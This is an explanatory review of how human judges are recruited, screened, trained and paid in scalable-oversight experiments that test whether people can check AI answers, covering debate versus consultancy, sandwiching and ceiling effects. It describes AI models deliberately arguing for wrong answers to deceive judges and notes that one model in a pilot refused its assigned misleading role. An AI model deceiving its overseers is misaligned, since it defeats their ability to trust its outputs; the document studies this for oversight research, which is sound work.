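# Recruiting, training, paying and giving feedback to human judges in experiments on checking AI answers

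## What do experiments on checking AI answers measure, and how do the judges affect the result?

AI systems answer many questions that their users could not answer alone, but someone still has to decide whether the answers are right. How hard that is depends partly on the output format, meaning what the system shows along with its answer. A worked solution, quotations from a source, or a transcript of two systems arguing for opposite answers may help a reader check the answer more than a bare figure would. Verification experiments test which formats people can check. Researchers show people, called judges, outputs whose correctness the researchers already know but the judges do not, and count how often the judges decide correctly. The resulting score, usually accuracy, is the measured checkability of the outputs.

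The score depends on the judges as well as the outputs. A mathematics student with ten minutes to spare will probably catch errors that a hurried crowdworker (someone hired through an online platform for short tasks, usually with little training) misses in the same solution. So a figure like "70% accuracy on worked solutions" describes how particular judges did on particular outputs.

### From question to score

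*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) sets out requirements for the questions used in experiments where people judge debates. The experimenters must know the true answer independently of the debate. The false answers must be plausible, because otherwise the honest side wins regardless of the judge's ability. The judge should not know the answer at the start, but must be able to check some of the facts. For example, nobody can usefully judge a debate about a coin flip that only the debaters saw. Irving and Askell acknowledge that these requirements are in tension, because the questions must be neither too hard nor too easy.

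The experimenters next need outputs, some correct and some incorrect. The incorrect ones may be a model's ordinary mistakes, errors the experimenters planted, or arguments a model wrote to mislead. The type of error matters a great deal, because finding a slip in arithmetic is a different task from finding a well-hidden false step. The judge then reads the question and the output, perhaps under a time limit, and accepts or rejects the output. The experimenters compare this verdict with the known answer.

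*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) borrows two properties from the theory of proof systems that together make an output format checkable. **Completeness** means that the system produces correct answers and the checker accepts them. **Soundness** means that the checker rejects every incorrect answer, including those that a system of the same kind produces to deceive it. Neither people nor models meet these standards perfectly outside formal mathematics, so the paper uses relaxed versions in which the checker should accept most correct solutions and few incorrect ones. An experiment can test soundness only against the wrong answers it includes, so a judge who rejects every careless mistake may still accept a wrong answer designed to deceive.

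Each property has a matching error. A false rejection, judging a correct output to be wrong, is a failure of completeness. A false acceptance, judging an incorrect output to be right, is a failure of soundness. On a balanced set, with as many correct outputs as incorrect ones, accuracy follows directly from the two rates:

accuracy = 1 − (false acceptance rate + false rejection rate) / 2

On a balanced set, where half the outputs are correct, a judge who accepts everything scores 50%, the same as flipping a coin. If nine outputs in ten were correct, the same judge would score 90% without reading any of them, which is why experiments use balanced sets. Even on a balanced set, two very different judges can get the same score. A judge who accepts half of the wrong outputs and rejects a tenth of the right ones scores 70%, and so does a judge who accepts a tenth of the wrong outputs and rejects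 half of the right ones. The first judge is much worse for safety because they accept more wrong outputs.

Real judges can be much better at accepting correct answers than at catching errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, among which the researchers had planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and raised a false alarm on 10% of the correct outputs. Those rates would give 67% accuracy if half the outputs were wrong, and about 78% with three correct outputs for every wrong one, which is close to the mix in that study. Neither accuracy figure shows that the experts missed more than half of the errors.

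The same study shows that the result depends on which response the experimenters count. Experts could say how far they agreed with the AI system's rating, and they could also revise their own. They agreed much less with the planted errors than with the correct outputs. Counting only revisions would suggest that they barely noticed the errors, because they revised 21% of their ratings after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct output.

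A false acceptance can also have two causes, which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats separately. The check may pass a false claim even when the person carries it out properly, or the person may carry it out wrongly. In a made-up example, suppose a perfectly executed check passes 5% of false claims and people carry it out wrongly 20% of the time. The chance that a false claim passes is then at most 25%. Better judges can reduce the 20%, but only a better format or a better check can reduce the 5%. An ordinary verification experiment records the accepted falsehoods without showing what caused each one, which is the main reason the effect of the choice of judges is hard to separate from what the experiment is meant to measure.

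### Why people with little time or knowledge stand in for future overseers

Many of these experiments come from research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that may be better than their supervisors at a task. Researchers have no answer key when a system exceeds every human expert, so they use weaker judges instead. In a design called sandwiching, the model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. The participants must get reliable answers with the model's help but without the experts'. Experts then grade the results, or researchers compare them with an existing set of correct answers. Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021, and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to test it.

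Bowman and colleagues created the gap in two ways. One group of participants answered specialised exam questions outside their own knowledge. Another group answered questions about short stories of around 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read, with five minutes for each question. Both groups could consult an unreliable AI assistant. (They chose answers themselves and did not accept or reject a finished one, so this was a close relative of a verification experiment.)

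Readers who lack time to read a whole story are a reasonable but imperfect substitute for overseers facing arguments beyond human ability. With more time, the readers could settle any dispute about the story by reading it, but the overseers have no equivalent way to check an argument. Results from hurried readers probably apply best to formats that save a judge from searching, and less well to formats meant to help a judge follow difficult reasoning.

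Researchers who use stand-ins as judges have to decide where to recruit them, whom to screen out, how much to train them, what to pay them for, whether to tell them if they were right, and how long each one keeps judging. These choices make up the judge set-up. Bowman and colleagues recruited through Surge AI, a data-labelling company that handled qualification and training. Surge paid at least $20 an hour, with no direct reward for correct answers. Participants saw the right answer after each question. Bowman and colleagues describe this as a compromise, because people who oversee a system on open questions would have no answer key to learn from.

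### Changes in level and changes in the gap between formats

A judge set-up can affect the results in two ways. It may raise or lower accuracy on every format by about the same amount, which is a change in level. For example, if training takes judges from 70% to 80% on one format and from 62% to 72% on another, the outputs look more checkable, but the gap between the formats is still 8 points. The set-up may also help more on one format than on another, which changes the gap. Only a change in the gap can alter which format looks most checkable.

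Here is an invented example, in which crowdworkers and trained judges assess the same outputs in formats A and B.

| Invented figures | Format A | Format B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 70% | 62% | 8 points |
| Trained judges | 86% | 85% | 1 point |

Training added 16 points on format A and 23 on format B. A researcher who had hired only crowdworkers would recommend A with some confidence, while one who had used only trained judges would conclude that the format hardly matters. Format A is ahead in both rows, so the ranking doesn't flip. It would flip if trained judges did better on B than on A, with scores such as 84% on A and 88% on B.

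In theory, the gap may depend on the judge's ability. Irving and Askell suggest that debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers, might help strong judges find the truth but lead weak judges to believe the more persuasive falsehood. Debate would then work only above some threshold of ability. They call this only an intuition, and add that the threshold could differ widely between questions.

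Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues to the judge for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites three earlier studies, with human and AI judges, in which judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found the same among people with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19, recruited through the online platform Prolific. Their final accuracy was 70.1% after debate and 60.0% after consultancy, and it was higher after debate in every belief group. This is decent evidence that debate's advantage holds for judges with different beliefs. It is weaker evidence about the effects of training or pay, because the groups did not differ in either.

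The size of the gap between debate and consultancy has turned out to be easier to change when the judges are AI models. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the researchers varied the judge model's size and its prompt. Debate scores stayed within 0.014 of each other on macro-F1, a scale from 0 to 1 that gives each class of answer equal weight, but consultancy scores shifted with both changes. Debate kept a lead of 0.073 in the comparison that the researchers consider cleanest. The original lead was larger, and they attribute the excess to an unusually low consultancy score. The original prompt had pushed the judge towards heavy scepticism, and under consultancy the judge had no independent critic to rely on. So part of debate's apparent advantage came from how the researchers had instructed the judge.

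*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that human judges became more accurate through debate and AI judges did not. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, debate lost its lead over consultancy entirely. This shows that the choice of judge can affect the comparison between formats. But people and language models differ much more than crowdworkers and trained people do, so the result doesn't show how much a more ordinary change, such as replacing crowdworkers with trained people, would matter.

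### Ceilings and floors

A gap can also shrink or grow because scores are near the top or bottom of the scale, where they bunch together and stop reflecting real differences. This is called a ceiling effect at the top and a floor effect at the bottom. Šimkovic and Träuble (2019), in *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor effect*, simulated experiments with two factors, the same structure as an experiment that tests two groups of judges on each of two formats. Ceiling and floor effects prevented standard tests from detecting the effect of either factor, or that one factor changed the effect of the other.

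In the invented figures, the score of 86% could be close to the ceiling, even though it is 14 points below 100%. If the answer key is wrong for 13% of the outputs, a judge who never makes a mistake scores 87%. Trained judges fall short of that by one point on format A and two on format B, and crowdworkers by 17 and 25. Measured by these shortfalls, trained judges do twice as badly on B as on A, and crowdworkers about one and a half times as badly. Format A would then have lost none of its advantage with trained judges, but the test would be too easy, or its answer key too faulty, to show it.

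If the answer key is sound and a careful judge could reach 100%, the ceiling explanation looks much weaker. More likely, training taught the judges to do something that format A had been doing for them. Perhaps format A marks the step most likely to contain an error, and trained judges check that step without the mark. Both explanations fit the same four percentages, so the researcher needs some idea of the highest achievable score before choosing between them.

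The floor on a balanced set is 50%, the score for guessing. Suppose that crowdworkers score 52% and 51% on two formats, and trained judges score 80% and 70%. Training may have created the difference between the formats, but it is just as possible that the outputs were too hard for any format to help crowdworkers by a visible amount. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* gives a real example of how the starting score matters. It explains why AI judges had gained from debate in an earlier experiment by noting that those judges could not know the correct statement in advance, so they began near chance and had more to gain.

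Ceilings and floors are the visible cases of a more general problem with scales, where equal steps on one measure can correspond to unequal steps on another. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, illustrate it with a 100-kilometre drive. Going from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while the same increase from 60 to 70 km/h saves about 14. Percentage accuracy may be a similarly uneven measure of how well a judge understands an output. If crowdworkers and trained judges both score higher with format A than with format B, and trained judges score higher than crowdworkers with both formats, some rescaling that keeps the scores in order will make the gap between formats the same for both groups. No such rescaling can remove a reversal, in which crowdworkers do better with A and trained judges do better with B.

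Differences in the size of an effect deserve attention as well as reversals in its direction. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, warn that a researcher who accepted only reversals would overlook important differences in size, and that a tidy result does not justify using a scale nobody can interpret. An organisation deciding whether to pay for format A cares about wrong verdicts per hundred, and on that scale format A prevents eight with crowdworkers and one with trained judges. Reporting the average of 4.5 points would not help, because it describes neither group.

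### Which judges to use depends on the question

The right choice of judges depends on what the experiment is meant to find out. Someone who wants to know whether ordinary readers can check an AI system's answers should recruit ordinary readers and leave them mostly untrained, because a highly practised panel would overstate how well such readers do. Someone who wants to know how well the best trained overseers could do needs to select judges, give them practice and probably pay them well, and a low score from crowdworkers is then nearly irrelevant. Irving and Askell treat how skilled people are as judges by default, whether researchers can pick out good judges, and whether they can train better ones as separate questions.

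A researcher who only wants to rank formats can use cheap judges, because the level of accuracy does not matter for that purpose. However, the judges' scores must not be near the floor or ceiling, and the ranking must be the same for the people who will eventually do the checking. The second condition is harder to verify because results from cheap judges alone cannot show that it holds.

An experiment's purpose can determine which participants' results to include. In each of Bowman and colleagues' two groups of five, one participant did so well without the assistant that it had little to add, and the researchers excluded both from the results. That made sense for a study of people who lack the knowledge or time to manage alone, but a study of how well the best human overseers can do would have had reason to keep them.

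## Are trained, returning judges more accurate than crowdworkers?

Trained, returning judges are probably more accurate than crowdworkers, though the best-known evidence is weak. A returning judge is trained for the task and takes part in many sessions, while a crowdworker may judge a handful of items and never come back. The evidence comes from two sets of experiments by overlapping teams at New York University (NYU), both based on the same collection of hard reading questions. In 2022, debate did not clearly help crowdworkers or freelancers. In 2023, a small group of practised judges reached 84% accuracy with debate, well above their score with a single adviser. Better judges may explain why debate clearly helped only in the 2023 experiments.

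Training and practice in judging are different from knowing the subject. Someone who has judged fifty debates may know nothing about programming. An experiment that replaces crowdworkers with professionals often changes both, so a rise in accuracy could come from either.

### Debates judged by crowdworkers and freelancers

The reading questions come from QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about passages of around 5,000 words, most of them science fiction stories. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) cut each question to two options, the correct answer and a tempting wrong one. They hired 14 freelance writers to argue for the options. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and came with one to three short quotations from the passage. The debate was "single-turn" because neither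 writer replied to the other.

The judges were 194 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short paid tasks. They had to have a good record on the site and pass a reading test, which 249 of 400 candidates did. Judges had the story on screen for 90 seconds, which is far too little time to read it but enough to search for a phrase. They saw only the story in one condition, the story and the quotations in another, and the story, quotations and arguments in a third. Workers rotated through all three conditions and never judged the same question twice.

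The quotations improved accuracy, but adding arguments did not improve it further. On the questions whose wrong option had met both of the researchers' tests for being tempting, about half of the total, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. On the remaining questions, accuracy was also a few points lower with arguments than with quotations alone. In a follow-up survey, nearly a quarter of the workers who replied said they had distrusted and ignored the arguments. Workers who reported reading the quotations did better than those who didn't, but reading the arguments made no significant difference.

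This experiment also gives a rough estimate of how much crowdworkers improve with practice. Among those who completed at least 50 tasks in a condition, accuracy rose by about four percentage points between the first ten tasks and the last ten. The rise was similar in all three conditions, so the gap between formats stayed about the same. Parrish and colleagues suggest that the workers may have got used to the task or found a moderately effective strategy. Workers who did well in one condition also tended to do well in the others, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.43.

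Each side in a real debate can answer the other, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tried again in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, adding a counter-argument to each of the original arguments. They also moved from Mechanical Turk to Upwork, a platform for hiring freelancers, because they wanted judges who would finish a whole batch of tasks. This produced a much more select group, since they hired only 32 of 144 applicants, favouring teachers, writers and lawyers, and after a pilot round kept the 16 who had done best.

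These judges had up to five minutes for each judgment and could abstain. They judged each question after the opening arguments and again after the counter-arguments. In a comparison condition, judges saw the story and quotations but no arguments. Under the first payment scheme, judges without arguments were right 74.8% of the time at both stages, while judges with arguments were right 72.8% of the time at first and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. Excluding abstentions, accuracy was about 81% without arguments and 78% with them. When the researchers changed the payments to encourage abstaining, both figures were 82% or 83%. None of the differences between the conditions with and without arguments was statistically significant.

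The freelancers look more accurate than the Mechanical Turk workers, who scored about 73% with quotations. But the freelancers had over three times as long and could decline the questions they found hardest, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from choosing better people. The more useful result is that the arguments still didn't help these more carefully chosen judges, at least with 16 judges and one round of replies.

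Poor arguments are an unlikely explanation, since the researchers rated them above 7 out of 10 on average. The questions may be part of the explanation, because some were about things like a story's mood, where both options were defensible to a degree and even an excellent judge would have little basis for choosing.

### Debates judged by a practised group

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the same 19 people served as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the NYU debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years. They completed 413 sessions between February and August 2023.

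The judge in these sessions saw only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted. Each debater wrote an opening statement without seeing the other's. The judge and the debaters then took turns. A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions, reported a probability for each answer on every turn, and decided when to stop. The scoring rewarded confidence in the correct answer and deducted a little for each extra round. In consultancy, the lone adviser could write twice as much per turn.

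Judges were right in 84% of 154 human debates and 74% of 96 human consultancies (p = 0.04). In the other 163 sessions, GPT-4 argued instead of humans, and judges' accuracy did not differ significantly between debate (78%) and consultancy (80%). Some questions had doubtful answer keys, so the researchers estimated that the highest achievable score was about 92.5%, which is 8.5 points above the result for human debate.

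The judges' accuracy varied a good deal. The top two judged 36 human debates between them and were right in all of them, and everyone in the top half scored at least 90%. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of how people oversee an AI system that is usually but not always correct, suggests training models to imitate the most successful judges. However, raw scores exaggerate differences in skill, because some judges will be lucky over a few dozen debates.

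Differences between judges could also distort the comparison of formats. The participants changed over the months, and the consultancies came later than many of the debates. If the stronger judges happened to do more of the debates, debate would look better than it is. Michael and colleagues therefore fitted a model in which the chance that judge j is right in setting s is

p(s, j) = σ(β₀ + β₁ₛ + u₀ⱼ + u₁ₛⱼ)

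Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. β₀ sets the level for human debate, and β₁ₛ moves it up or down for another setting, such as human consultancy. The term u₀ⱼ is judge j's general skill, and u₁ₛⱼ allows that judge to be unusually good or bad in one setting. With these terms included, accuracy was still lower in consultancy than in debate, but the difference was only just significant (p = 0.0487).

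Converted back into percentages, the model's estimates give a typical judge an accuracy of about 86% in human debate and 75% in human consultancy. A judge whose general skill is one standard deviation above the typical level would score about 90% in debate, and one the same distance below would score about 79%. So even within this hand-picked group, the gap between a fairly good judge and a fairly poor one was about as large as the gap between the two formats. These are rough figures from a small sample, but they are a good reason to care about who does the judging.

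The model can only adjust for differences among the 19 participants. None of them was an untrained crowdworker, so it can't estimate how crowdworkers would have done. The participants also had room to improve. The researchers reviewed the roughly two dozen debates that judges got wrong. In 38% of them the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side, and in 25% the judge had stopped after a single round. The researchers think further training could prevent many such mistakes.

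### Why the contrast does not isolate the judges

The experiments differed in nearly everything that could affect a judge's accuracy.

| | Single-turn debate | Two-turn debate | Open-ended debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 194 Mechanical Turk workers | 16 selected Upwork freelancers | 19 NYU participants |
| Access to the story | Whole story, 90 seconds | Whole story, up to 5 minutes per judgment | Only what debaters quoted |
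| Exchange | One argument per side | One argument and one reply per side | As many rounds as the judge wanted, 2.7 on average |
| Could the judge ask questions? | No | No | Yes |
| Comparison condition | Story and quotations without arguments | Story and quotations without arguments | One adviser, wrong half the time |

Michael and colleagues themselves point to three of these differences: the length of the debates, the judge's questions and access to the story. They add that their accuracy figures are not comparable with the earlier ones. Length matters because nobody can answer a lie in a single-turn debate, whereas a debater who might face another round risks being exposed. Questions let a judge clear up a confusion that would otherwise decide the verdict. Access to the story may matter most, because a judge who can search the whole text may reasonably pay little attention to the arguments.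 A judge who sees only quotations has to rely on the debaters, so a good debate can help much more.

The questions and the debaters changed too. Michael and colleagues used only questions that every careful reader in the original dataset had answered correctly, which should have removed many questions with arguable answers. College debaters are probably better than freelance writers at attacking an opponent's case.

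The studies also compared debate with different things, which is easier to overlook. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help judges who already have a story and some helpful quotations. Michael and colleagues tested whether two opposed debaters help judges more than one adviser who may be lying, and their dishonest human advisers fooled the judge 40% of the time. Debate could easily be better than that adviser and still be no better than a few well-chosen quotations. So the two results don't contradict each other, and we don't need a difference in judges to reconcile them.

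Two other comparisons suggest that practised judges are neither sufficient nor necessary for debate to beat consultancy. In the NYU experiment, largely the same pool of judges saw no benefit from debate when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. GPT-4 quoted much less useful evidence and was poor at arguing for wrong answers, which made its consultancies easier to judge. It is now an old model, so this is weak evidence about debates between current models. In the COVID-19 experiment described earlier, debate also beat consultancy, though *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports that its Prolific judges completed on average only 8.8 debate tasks and 6.6 consultancy tasks each.

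A small group of practised people judged the NYU debates, which were about stories they had not seen, with 84% accuracy, and the best of them did considerably better. Individual skill makes a difference of perhaps ten points. Practice improved crowdworkers' accuracy by about four points on a related task. These experiments don't show how crowdworkers would have done on the NYU debates. They could plausibly have scored well below 84%, but the low figures from 2022 are not evidence of that, because those judges were doing a different task.

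### Both kinds of judge on the same items

A fairer comparison gives crowdworkers and trained people the same outputs. The clearest example had people rate stories rather than verify answers. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, used 200 story prompts, each with one story by a person and one by GPT-2, an early language model. Mechanical Turk workers and three English teachers rated the stories from 1 to 5 on grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability. These ratings had no correct answers, but the human stories were plainly better, so a competent rater should have scored them higher on most counts.

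Workers who saw one kind of story at a time rated the human stories barely higher than the GPT-2 stories, while the teachers rated them much higher. The table gives the average rating of the human stories minus that of the GPT-2 stories. The first row has ranges because three different groups of workers rated the human stories on different days.

| Raters and presentation | Coherence | Relevance |
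|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, one story at a time | 0.10 to 0.29 | 0.02 to 0.27 |
| Crowdworkers, both stories side by side | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| Teachers, one story at a time | 0.65 | 1.28 |

Showing the workers the two stories together closed roughly half of the gap between them and the teachers (middle row). The teachers never rated the stories side by side, though they thought it would have made the job easier. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the format would have helped them less than it helped the workers.

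It also doesn't show which of the teachers' advantages mattered. Teachers judge the grammar and logic of written English as part of their work. They also got far more practice, because each teacher rated all 400 stories while most workers rated one or two. The teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a consistent scale. The workers also put in less effort. On average across the experiments, about 42% of the crowd ratings came from people whose median time per story was under 40 seconds.

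Karpinska and colleagues repeated the comparison with three certified teachers hired through Upwork and got similar results, so the teachers' success did not depend on the researchers' personal contacts. But in both versions the teachers rated all the human stories before they saw any by GPT-2, which might have affected their ratings. *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) tested this by giving some teachers the GPT-2 stories first and another three teachers the two kinds mixed at random. Teachers still favoured the human stories, except on grammar, where the preference was unclear. Story order is therefore not a good explanation for their preference, but these experiments don't separate the effect of subject knowledge from that of practice.

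Training can be studied separately from subject knowledge. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021) varied how evaluators prepared for a related task, telling machine-written text from human text, and concluded that untrained evaluators are poorly equipped for the task. It also cites earlier work by Ippolito and colleagues in which trained evaluators recognised GPT-2's text 71.4% of the time, but that figure comes from a different experiment, so it cannot be used to calculate how much training helped.

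How much worse crowdworkers do than experts seems to depend on what they are judging. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, describes a study in which crowdworkers agreed so little with linguists that some automatic scores matched the linguists' ratings better than the crowdworkers did. Another study it cites found that experts were needed to judge whether a text was useful or repetitive, but that crowdworkers could judge other aspects of quality. A third found that Mechanical Turk workers tended to judge a text more by its form than by its content. That would be a serious weakness in a verification experiment, where a wrong answer is often as well written as a right one.

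More recent work with AI answers fits this pattern. In *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (2025), crowdworkers compared pairs of answers, some written by people and some by language models, that were based on retrieved documents. The researchers gave more weight to workers who seemed more competent, then checked a sample of the results against expert judgments and found no sign of systematic failure. But they had left factual correctness out of the task, because judging it would have required comparing each answer closely with its sources. The result is encouraging for crowdsourced opinions about answer quality, but it provides almost no evidence about whether crowdworkers can catch false statements.

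*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) shows how hard it is to tell afterward why crowd judgments are weak. 468 Prolific workers assessed 900 responses by AI assistants, with about five assessments per response. Agreement between one worker and the average of the others was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement between OpenAI's model o3 and the workers' average was 0.58. When the researchers reviewed cases where the model and the workers disagreed, they mostly sided with the model. They suggest that the workers may have lacked knowledge of the subject or spent too little time on each response. These problems need different remedies, since more careful work won't supply missing knowledge, but the study didn't vary the workers' knowledge or the time they spent.

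### Practised judges who do not know the subject

The reading experiments mostly avoid the problem of subject knowledge. Judges don't need specialist knowledge to follow a science fiction story, and in 91% of the NYU debates the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Overseers of advanced AI systems, however, may lack the knowledge to understand the evidence even when they can see all of it.

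*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots meant to reproduce that situation. The judges were five people without programming experience who had already judged debates in an earlier research project. Each question showed a short program, an input and two possible outputs, and the judge decided which output was right. Language models argued for the answers, as debaters or as a single consultant, and the judges could search the web.

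In the first pilot, the judges were right in 8 of 10 debates and all 10 consultancies. In the second, which used harder programs and a different model, they were right in 8 of 10 debates and 9 of 10 consultancies. Across both pilots, they were right in three more consultancies than debates, a difference that could easily be chance. The high scores are a bigger problem. Judges who cannot program were right in 19 of 20 consultancies, even though the consultant was often assigned the wrong answer, so the consultants did little to test their judgment.

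The models, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, were bad at arguing for wrong answers. On easy programs they were vague or contradicted themselves, and Claude 3 Opus sometimes refused to mislead or switched to the correct side. On hard programs the model defending the right answer also made too many mistakes. Judges could often reach the right verdict without understanding the program, by noticing which model was inconsistent. The team dropped the project in that form and described the result as a failure of the set-up, not as evidence against debate.

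The judges' lack of programming knowledge did show in their searches. They seldom used the search engine, and their queries were usually poor. Several times a judge searched only for the name of a variable, which is made up by the programmer and explains nothing about how the language works. To find the right thing, the judge would have had to know which words in the program belonged to the language, and experience of judging debates had not taught them that. A reader of the write-up suggested that judges could ask both models what to search for to check the models' claims, which needs no programming knowledge.

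## How do screening and exclusion rules change the result?

Most screening and exclusion rules raise measured accuracy by removing weak or careless judges. A few lower it by removing judges who are too good. In a small experiment, either kind of rule can affect the result as much as the output format does. In *Confirmation bias*, for example, ten people answered 48 hard two-choice questions with web search and no AI help, and averaged 73%. The best two scored 90% and 88%, and the worst two scored 58% and 50%. Excluding the worst two would raise the average to about 78%, and excluding the best two would lower it to about 69%.

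### What each stage of selection does

Selection begins with the choice of platform. For the first of its two studies, *Confirmation bias* recruited 192 people through Prolific and accepted only those with an approval rate (the share of their past work that clients had accepted) of at least 97%. A high approval rate suggests that someone follows instructions, but it is weaker evidence that they can find a false step in an argument. This stage therefore probably removes some careless people and leaves a wide range of skill among the rest.

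A qualification test raises judges' average accuracy and narrows its spread if the test predicts performance on the real task. Tests of general reasoning may not predict it well. Among the Prolific participants, accuracy correlated only weakly with scores on a numeracy test (0.25) and a logical deduction test (0.15), and it had no significant relationship with scores on two other reasoning tests. But each participant answered only four questions in the main task, so luck strongly affected their accuracy and could have hidden a stronger relationship.

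A short test is unreliable even if it uses the right kind of question. Suppose that 30 candidates have true accuracies averaging 75%, with a standard deviation of 8 points, and the researchers drop the nine who score lowest on a test. If the test measured skill perfectly, the average would rise to about 79% and the standard deviation would fall to 5.6 points. On a test of 24 questions, luck typically moves a score by almost nine points, so the average would rise to just under 78% and the standard deviation would fall only to 7 points.

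A training round changes the judges as well as selecting them. Practice should raise their average performance, but the spread could narrow if the weak judges catch up or widen if the strong ones learn faster. Some people also drop out, and the researchers see who is reliable. The second study in *Confirmation bias* used 106 freelancers from Upwork who had already completed a small version of the task and had seemed prompt, committed and cooperative.

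These freelancers were committed but still made errors. For each question, they read an AI system's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes checking it online. On average, checking made them more confident in the answer even when it was wrong. Their final accuracy was 74%, or 73% for those who also received AI-written suggestions about what to look up. Screening for diligence probably reduces careless mistakes, but it seems to do little about a bias that careful people also have.

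Attention checks mainly remove the least attentive judges. In the Prolific study, the researchers excluded and replaced anyone who averaged under two minutes per question or got more than three comprehension questions wrong. They had registered these rules in advance, so they could not choose rules to get the result they preferred. If formats differ in length, a two-minute minimum could exclude judges who read a one-line answer carefully and keep judges who skimmed a long debate.

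Researchers can also remove judges after collecting the data. They can bias the result most easily at this stage because they already know how each judge scored.

### Choosing judges without an answer key

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) avoided selecting judges by their accuracy on hard questions. Future overseers would have no answer key with which to measure that accuracy.

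Their experiment used the QuALITY stories and hid the full text from the judges, as the NYU experiment had, but all the debaters were AI models. The researchers recruited 30 people through Pareto, a platform that finds workers by referral, and asked for fluent English and strong general reasoning. They paid $35 an hour for training, testing and the experiments.

In the first week, the recruits practised on 24 easy questions about magazine articles and saw the correct answer after each one. They also saw a score meant to encourage honest confidence reports, which confused many of them. In the second week, they judged 24 hard questions about science fiction stories and did not learn the answers. The researchers then removed everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with the consensus, along with everyone whose written explanations they had rated as low quality. This left 21 of the 30 judges.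 A quarter of 30 is seven or eight people, so the explanation rule alone must have removed only one or two of the nine excluded.

When the researchers checked accuracy afterwards, it ranked the workers in much the same order as agreement had. A little algebra shows why this can happen. Suppose that the consensus on a two-choice question is right with probability c, and that a judge with accuracy a makes mistakes independently of it. The judge agrees with the consensus when both are right or both are wrong, so

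agreement rate = ac + (1 − a)(1 − c)

If the consensus is right 95% of the time, a judge with 90% accuracy agrees with it 86% of the time, and one with 60% accuracy agrees 59% of the time. Agreement is therefore a good substitute for accuracy as long as the consensus is usually right and judges don't make the same mistakes. On questions that fool most people, the rule would penalise the few judges who got them right. Khan and colleagues generated a new transcript for each judge, so one misleading argument could not fool the whole group, though judges could still all be fooled by the question itself.

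The 21 judges then made 953 judgments on 47 new questions, without being told whether they were right. They were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. In a separate test where judges saw only the question and the two answers, they were right 60% of the time. Debate's lead over consultancy was statistically significant both when judges read a finished transcript and when they could ask questions along the way.

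Better debaters are a likely reason AI debates helped here but not in the NYU experiment. Khan and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo. It wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another copy of the model picked the most persuasive one. Human judges were less accurate when the debaters were weaker models.

The nine people who failed the screening never took the main test, so the experiment doesn't show how much the screening affected the result. When the researchers reviewed the mistakes, they found that inattention by the judge contributed to 25% of the wrong verdicts in debates, while poor choice of evidence by the honest debater contributed to 67%. Judges got 12% of debates wrong, so perfectly attentive judges would have raised accuracy by at most about three percentage points.

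Judges' accuracy varied more in consultancy than in debate, mainly because some judges handled dishonest consultants much better than others did. Screening may therefore have mattered more in consultancy. If so, a less selected group would have been less accurate in both formats, but the drop would have been bigger in consultancy, and debate's lead would have been larger than ten points. This is tentative, because each judge faced only about eleven dishonest consultants and some of the variation must be luck.

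### Leaving out judges who know too much

Bowman and colleagues, by contrast, left out the participant who performed best unaided in each of their two groups of five, so the published averages cover only the remaining four. One group answered exam questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice tests in many subjects, and the other answered QuALITY questions. The table below gives averages for all five, recalculated from the published figures.

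| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded participant, without AI help | 84% | 89% |
| Other four, without AI help | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| All five, without AI help | 62.6% | 56.7% |
| AI model alone, best result | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Other four, with AI help | 75.4% | 76.8% |

The exclusions lowered the unaided averages by 5 points on MMLU and 8 on QuALITY. Luck doesn't plausibly explain the two high scores. Each person answered 100 questions in this condition, so chance would typically move a score by four or five points, and the gaps were 27 and 40. Bowman and colleagues couldn't completely rule out cheating, but they concluded from other contact with the two participants that one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading.

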